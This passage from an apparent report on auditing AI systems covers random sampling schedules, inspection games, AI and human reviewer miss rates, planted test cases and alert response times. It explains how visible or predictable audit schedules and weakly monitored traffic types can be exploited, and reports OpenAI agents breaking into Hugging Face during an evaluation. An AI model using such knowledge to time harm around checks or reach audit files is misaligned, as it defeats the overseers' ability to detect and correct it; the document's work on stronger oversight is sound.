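|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals, secret random start | Almost 100% | 0% |
| One random time in each block | 75% | Close to 0% if the offender can wait |
| Each gap drawn at random between 0 and 2T | 75% | 50% |
| Independent random times | 63% | 63% |

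If the offender can see the checks, the schedule that otherwise does best becomes the worst. An auditor who reads copies of outputs from a log can probably keep the checks invisible, but if there is any doubt, checking at independently chosen times is safer. Drawing single outputs independently is also safe, however the offender times the harmful ones.

Plans that adjust the sampling rate are also risky if outsiders can see the current rate. Dodge's factory plan performs worst when defects appear only while the inspector is sampling rather than checking every item. That pattern is unrealistic for a production line, but a person who could see when full inspection ended could cause it.

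### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied this contest since the early 1960s, when Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed inspections under arms-control agreements. In the simplest version, an inspector decides each day whether to check, and a possible offender decides whether to break the rules. An offender gains g if there is no check that day and loses L if there is one.

No predictable choice is stable. If the inspector never checks, the offender breaks the rules every day, so the inspector should start checking. If the inspector checks every day, the offender behaves, so the checks are a waste of money. The only stable solution is for both to act at random. The inspector checks with the probability q at which breaking the rules brings no gain on average:

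(1 − q)g − qL = 0, so q = g/(g + L).

If the loss is nine times the gain, q is 10%. Likewise, if a check costs c and catching an offence is worth b to the inspector, the offender breaks the rules on a fraction c/b of days. A heavier penalty therefore lets the inspector check less often, but in this solution it does not reduce the number of offences.

An inspector who can make a binding announcement does better, because announcing a probability of checking slightly above q makes breaking the rules unprofitable every day. The inspector can therefore publish the rate of checks and needs to keep only the random draws secret. EPA published the monitoring dates, so the chance of monitoring was zero on five days out of six. A random one-in-six chance each day would use the same number of filters and deter a polluter whose loss from being caught was more than five times the gain from breaking the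 rules, although unpredictable visits would cost more to organise.

The same reasoning shows how often an auditor must check an AI system to deter a deliberate burst. With independent random times, the average interval must be shorter than

d / ln(1 + g/L).

For a 16-hour burst and a loss nine times the gain, that is 152 hours, or about six days. If the loss only equals the gain, it is 23 hours. Deterrence can require far fewer checks than reliable detection. If some hours offer a larger gain, the auditor should check them more often. If the gain triples and the loss stays the same, q rises from 10% to 25%. But the auditor should keep checking the other hours too, or the system could cause harm then without being caught.

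All this applies only to people who have something to lose. An anonymous user with a disposable account may lose almost nothing when caught, which pushes q towards 100%. Penalties have no effect on faulty updates, so the auditor still needs enough checks to catch accidents.

### Who could know an AI system's audit schedule

A developer's own staff are the most likely to know the schedule, because the developer usually runs the system, its log and much of the monitoring. Anthropic, for example, has run the automated reviews of its own high-risk evaluations, and xAI provided the public account of when Grok's July 2025 burst began and ended. Developers are in much the same position as local agencies that run their own air monitors, though the Anthropic and xAI cases do not show anyone avoiding an audit. An outside auditor should therefore draw the random samples, and only after the system has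 copied its outputs to storage that the developer's staff cannot alter.

Some information about the checks is public, such as the share of each type of traffic that Anthropic's monitors read. If the monitors draw outputs independently, someone who knows these shares still can't tell which outputs will be read, but can tell which types of traffic are monitored least. A developer should therefore set each share high enough to work even if everyone knows it.

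The AI system itself could also learn the schedule if it can reach the files. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which is a good reason to keep the schedule and the random draws on a computer that the system cannot reach, even though that evaluation was not an audit of a public service. Auditors should also read ordinary outputs, not only answers to test questions. Zou compares the air-pollution gap to cheating on vehicle emissions tests, in which cars ran cleaner than they did on the road.

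An auditor can look for the same kind of gap in an AI system by comparing checked hours with unchecked ones. If a screen flags 200 outputs an hour on average and the auditor checks one randomly chosen hour each day, the checked hours should contain about 6,000 flags in a month, with a standard deviation of about 77. A 7% shortfall would stand out within a month. A 1.6% shortfall would take longer to detect, but over a year it would exceed four standard deviations. These figures assume that flags occur independently, and if they cluster, the auditor needs a longer record. The screen has to run on every output, including those from unchecked hours, just as the satellite passed over on days when the monitors were off.

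## Testing a scheme and acting on its alarms

Most of the detection probabilities so far assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful output. Real reviewers miss some harm and flag some harmless replies, and a company may take hours or days to act on a correct finding. An auditor can measure much of this error and delay before a burst occurs.

### Harm that reviewers miss

If the reviewer recognises a share s of the harmful outputs they read, and the misses are independent, the detection probability under uniform sampling falls from 1 − (1 − f)^K to

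1 − (1 − fs)^K.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured s for four AI judges, using 596 answers to harmful requests that three people had labelled. One was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were small general-purpose models given short instructions. The table applies these results to a burst of 300 harmful outputs with f = 1%, which a perfect reviewer would detect 95% of the time.

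| Judge | Share of harmful answers recognised (s) | Detection if misses are independent | Detection if the judge recognises all of a burst or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 86% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 41% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 16% | 6% |

Gao did not tune the instructions, which may explain part of the low figures, and larger models may well do better.

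Like a screen, a reviewer may recognise either all the outputs of a burst or none of them. The detection probability is then s × [1 − (1 − f)^K], which cannot exceed s however many outputs are sampled. The formula also overstates the detection probability in less extreme cases. If a reviewer recognises 90% of the outputs in half of all bursts and 10% in the other half, s averages 50% and the formula gives 78%, but the true detection probability is 60%.

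Tests of AI judges show that their errors follow patterns. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio input, compares a judge's verdicts with human labels on 500 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 43 safe answers, all of which began with a refusal and then discussed the danger harmlessly. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge checked 270 answers and missed 26 harmful ones, which involved subtle kinds of harm. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, but this is the share of all 270 answers, not of the harmful ones. The judge's precision implies that about 194 answers were harmful, so it missed about 13% of them.

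Recognition can also drop when the kind of output changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compares four judges' verdicts with human labels on answers from several models and attack methods. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was unusually hard because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obviously harmless ones.

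An auditor therefore can't assume that s from a developer's published test will hold in the next burst. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an "auto mode" in which a model reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's figures, as repeated in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic ones. With only 52 real cases, sampling error alone means that the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the same system on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where it missed 81% of the unsafe actions. Some of those actions, such as file edits, bypassed the reviewing model, but it still missed 70% of the ones it examined.

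Human reviewers also make mistakes and disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking reviewers how sure they are may not help identify their mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent, and their confidence was about the same on every task although their success at finding defects varied widely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* claims that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure, including in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, but Anthropic was judging its own product.

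### False positives when harm is rare

If a share p of outputs is harmful and the reviewer wrongly flags a share a of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are correct is

sp / [sp + a(1 − p)].

The judge in the SARSteer test correctly flagged 183 of 186 harmful answers (98%) and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (14%). Suppose it reads 10,000 outputs a day from the invented text service, where one output in 10,000 is normally harmful. It would flag about one harmful output and 1,370 harmless ones. If a person needs two minutes to check each flag, checking a day's flags would take 46 hours. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, the figure Anthropic reports for auto mode on real requests, the judge would wrongly flag 40 outputs a day, and checking would take about 80 minutes. The judge would probably wrongly flag less than 14% of safe outputs in ordinary traffic, which contains fewer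 refusals of dangerous requests than SARSteer's test did.

Too many flags also make reviewers less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that a monitor that sends a person 500 actions a day gives worse protection than one that sends five, because tired reviewers start to approve everything.

Flags also wait longer as reviewers approach full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, where flags arrive at random and checking times vary randomly, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(capacity − arrival rate). If a reviewer can check 60 flags an hour and 50 arrive, the average is six minutes. If 58 arrive, it is 30 minutes, and above 60 the queue grows without limit. A burst adds flags, so its own flags take longer to reach. Checking the most severe flags first keeps the worst cases from waiting behind minor ones.

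### Planting known examples

The most direct way to measure s is to slip known harmful outputs into the reviewer's normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) did this with breast X-rays in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the routine screening work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. The share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers.

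In the later session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, so those seven were not too faint to see. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to rarity, because people who seldom see a target are less willing to report one. But the settings also differed in that one was real clinical work and the other was plainly an experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when targets were rare, possibly because the task was easy. Still, reviewers may score much better when an auditor tests them on a batch that is half harmful than they do on an ordinary day.

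Planting too many examples can change how reviewers behave. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether fake targets would keep people alert in a simulated screening task. Participants found more targets, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled, so they were no better at telling targets from non-targets.

The auditor could plant five of the 500 outputs a reviewer reads each day, or 50 in ten working days. If the reviewer recognises 35 of the 50, s is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The auditor needs a separate set for each kind of harm, because a reviewer who recognises every recipe for a poison may still miss subtle incitement. The planted outputs should look like the rest of the queue, and the auditor must exclude them from estimates of the real harm rate. The hospital's radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried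 to file an abnormal report on it, so no one acted on a report about a fictitious patient.

Examples placed in the review queue test only the reviewer. To test the whole scheme, the auditor can add a complete burst, such as 300 harmful outputs within an hour, to a copy of the log that the computer samples. If no alarm follows, the auditor can trace the failure to the draw, the reviewer or the alarm rule.

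### Replaying past bursts

An auditor who has the full log of a past incident can run the scheme on it as if the incident were happening now. If the scheme samples at random, a single run may catch the burst by luck, so the auditor should repeat the draw perhaps 1,000 times and record how often and when the alarm goes off. The auditor should also shift the burst to other hours and days to see whether the sampling schedule affects detection.

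OpenAI has replayed recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident through "auto-review", a model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. In preliminary experiments, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. This is useful evidence about how it would handle a repeat of that incident, but weaker evidence about how it would handle a different one. The same is true of any scheme that its developers improved after studying the incident they replay. To make the test fairer, an auditor can set some incidents aside and use them only after the design is final.

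Logs of past incidents also contain only the harm that someone noticed. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, by an OpenAI employee, describes the company's monitor. One reader objected that catching everything employees had already reported was a low bar, and asked how the monitor performs against attacks designed to evade it. The employee replied that such testing was a high priority. For kinds of harm that have never occurred or never been noticed, the auditor has to test the scheme on an invented burst.

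### Simulating bursts and reporting the results

To simulate a burst, the auditor takes an ordinary week of logged traffic and adds an artificial burst of a chosen duration, size and kind of harm at a random time. A computer then draws the sample, marks each harmful output in it as caught or missed at the rate measured with planted examples, and applies the alarm rule. After 10,000 repetitions, the estimated detection probability has a chance error of at most about one percentage point either way. The auditor repeats this for every combination of duration, size and kind, and simulates shared misses as well as independent ones.

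The table shows the results for a simple scheme, which can also be calculated with formulas. The auditor samples 1% of outputs, the reviewer reads them immediately, and a single output recognised as harmful raises the alarm. The reviewer recognises 90% of obvious harm and 10% of subtle harm, and each miss is independent of the others.

| Duration | Harmful outputs (K) | Kind of harm | Detection probability | Average delay in the bursts detected |
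|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3,300 | Obvious | Over 99.9% | 32 minutes |
| 16 hours | 3,300 | Subtle | 96% | 4.2 hours |
| 1 hour | 300 | Obvious | 93% | 18 minutes |
| 1 hour | 300 | Subtle | 26% | 29 minutes |
| 1 hour | 5 | Obvious | 4% | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 5 | Subtle | 0.5% | 30 minutes |

The average detection probability over the six rows is 53%, far from the figure for any single row. With the same scheme, the average would also change if the auditor simulated more large bursts and fewer small ones. A report should therefore give the whole table. It should also give the rate of false alarms, because a scheme that raises an alarm every hour would score well in both of the last columns.

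### From a harmful output to a decision

Reviewers can rarely read outputs immediately. The time from the start of a burst to an intervention has four parts: the wait until the sample includes a harmful output that the reviewer will recognise, the time that output spends in the review queue, the time a second person takes to confirm the finding, and the time managers take to decide what to do. An hour's delay at any stage adds as many harmful outputs as the burst produces in an hour.

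Requiring confirmation can also cause reviewers to dismiss outputs that are harmful. If two people each recognise 90% of harmful outputs and their misses are independent, they will both recognise only 81%.

Deciding how to act on an alarm can take longer than all the steps before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert on 27 June 2026 did not stop the run in which OpenAI's agents were working. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

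Companies can shorten this stage by agreeing in advance what to do when nobody is sure whether an alert is real. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

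Pausing by default makes sense when it is expected to prevent more harm than it causes. Let q be the probability that the alarm is real, h the number of harmful outputs per hour in a burst, and c the harm done by an hour's pause, measured in harmful outputs. Pausing is worthwhile if qh > c. If h = 200 and there is only a 10% chance that the alarm is real, a pause is justified if each hour of it does less harm than 20 harmful outputs.

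### A larger sample or a faster review

Suppose the auditor of the text service has an extra $1,000 a day. The money would pay for either reading 1,000 more outputs or adding shifts that cut the average time in the review queue from four hours to two. Confirming a find and making the decision take one hour each. The burst lasts 16 hours and produces 208 harmful outputs an hour. Outputs of this kind are so rare in ordinary times that finding one is enough to act on. The reviewer recognises 90% of the harmful outputs they read.

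Let L be the total time from drawing the output to the intervention, which is six hours now and four with faster review. Even if the auditor drew a recognisable output at the very start, the intervention could prevent only the harm from the last 16 − L hours, or H = 208 × (16 − L) harmful outputs. Subtracting the average loss while waiting for that first output leaves

H − (1 − e^(−fsH))/(fs)

harmful outputs prevented, on average.

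| Outputs read per day now | Harmful outputs prevented now | With 1,000 more outputs a day | With a queue of two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 184 | 1,202 | 261 |
| 1,000 | 1,143 | 1,541 | 1,506 |
| 10,000 | 1,972 | 1,982 | 2,389 |

An auditor who reads only 100 outputs a day usually misses the burst entirely, so faster review seldom helps. At 1,000 a day, a larger sample and faster review prevent about the same amount of harm. At 10,000 a day, the first recognisable output enters the sample after about half an hour, so even reading every output the service produces would prevent only about 110 more harmful ones, while cutting the queue by two hours would prevent 417 more. These figures assume that a larger sample doesn't lengthen the queue. If the same staff must read it, the queue can grow so much that a larger sample prevents less harm than a smaller one.

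Neither improvement would prevent any harm in a one-hour burst, because the burst would be over before the reviewer opened the first output. OpenAI's two 30-minute limits also add up to an hour, the full length of the burst. To shorten such a burst, the operator needs an automatic response. For example, the system could switch off the affected feature as soon as a reliable monitor raises a severe alarm, and people could decide afterwards whether to restore it.
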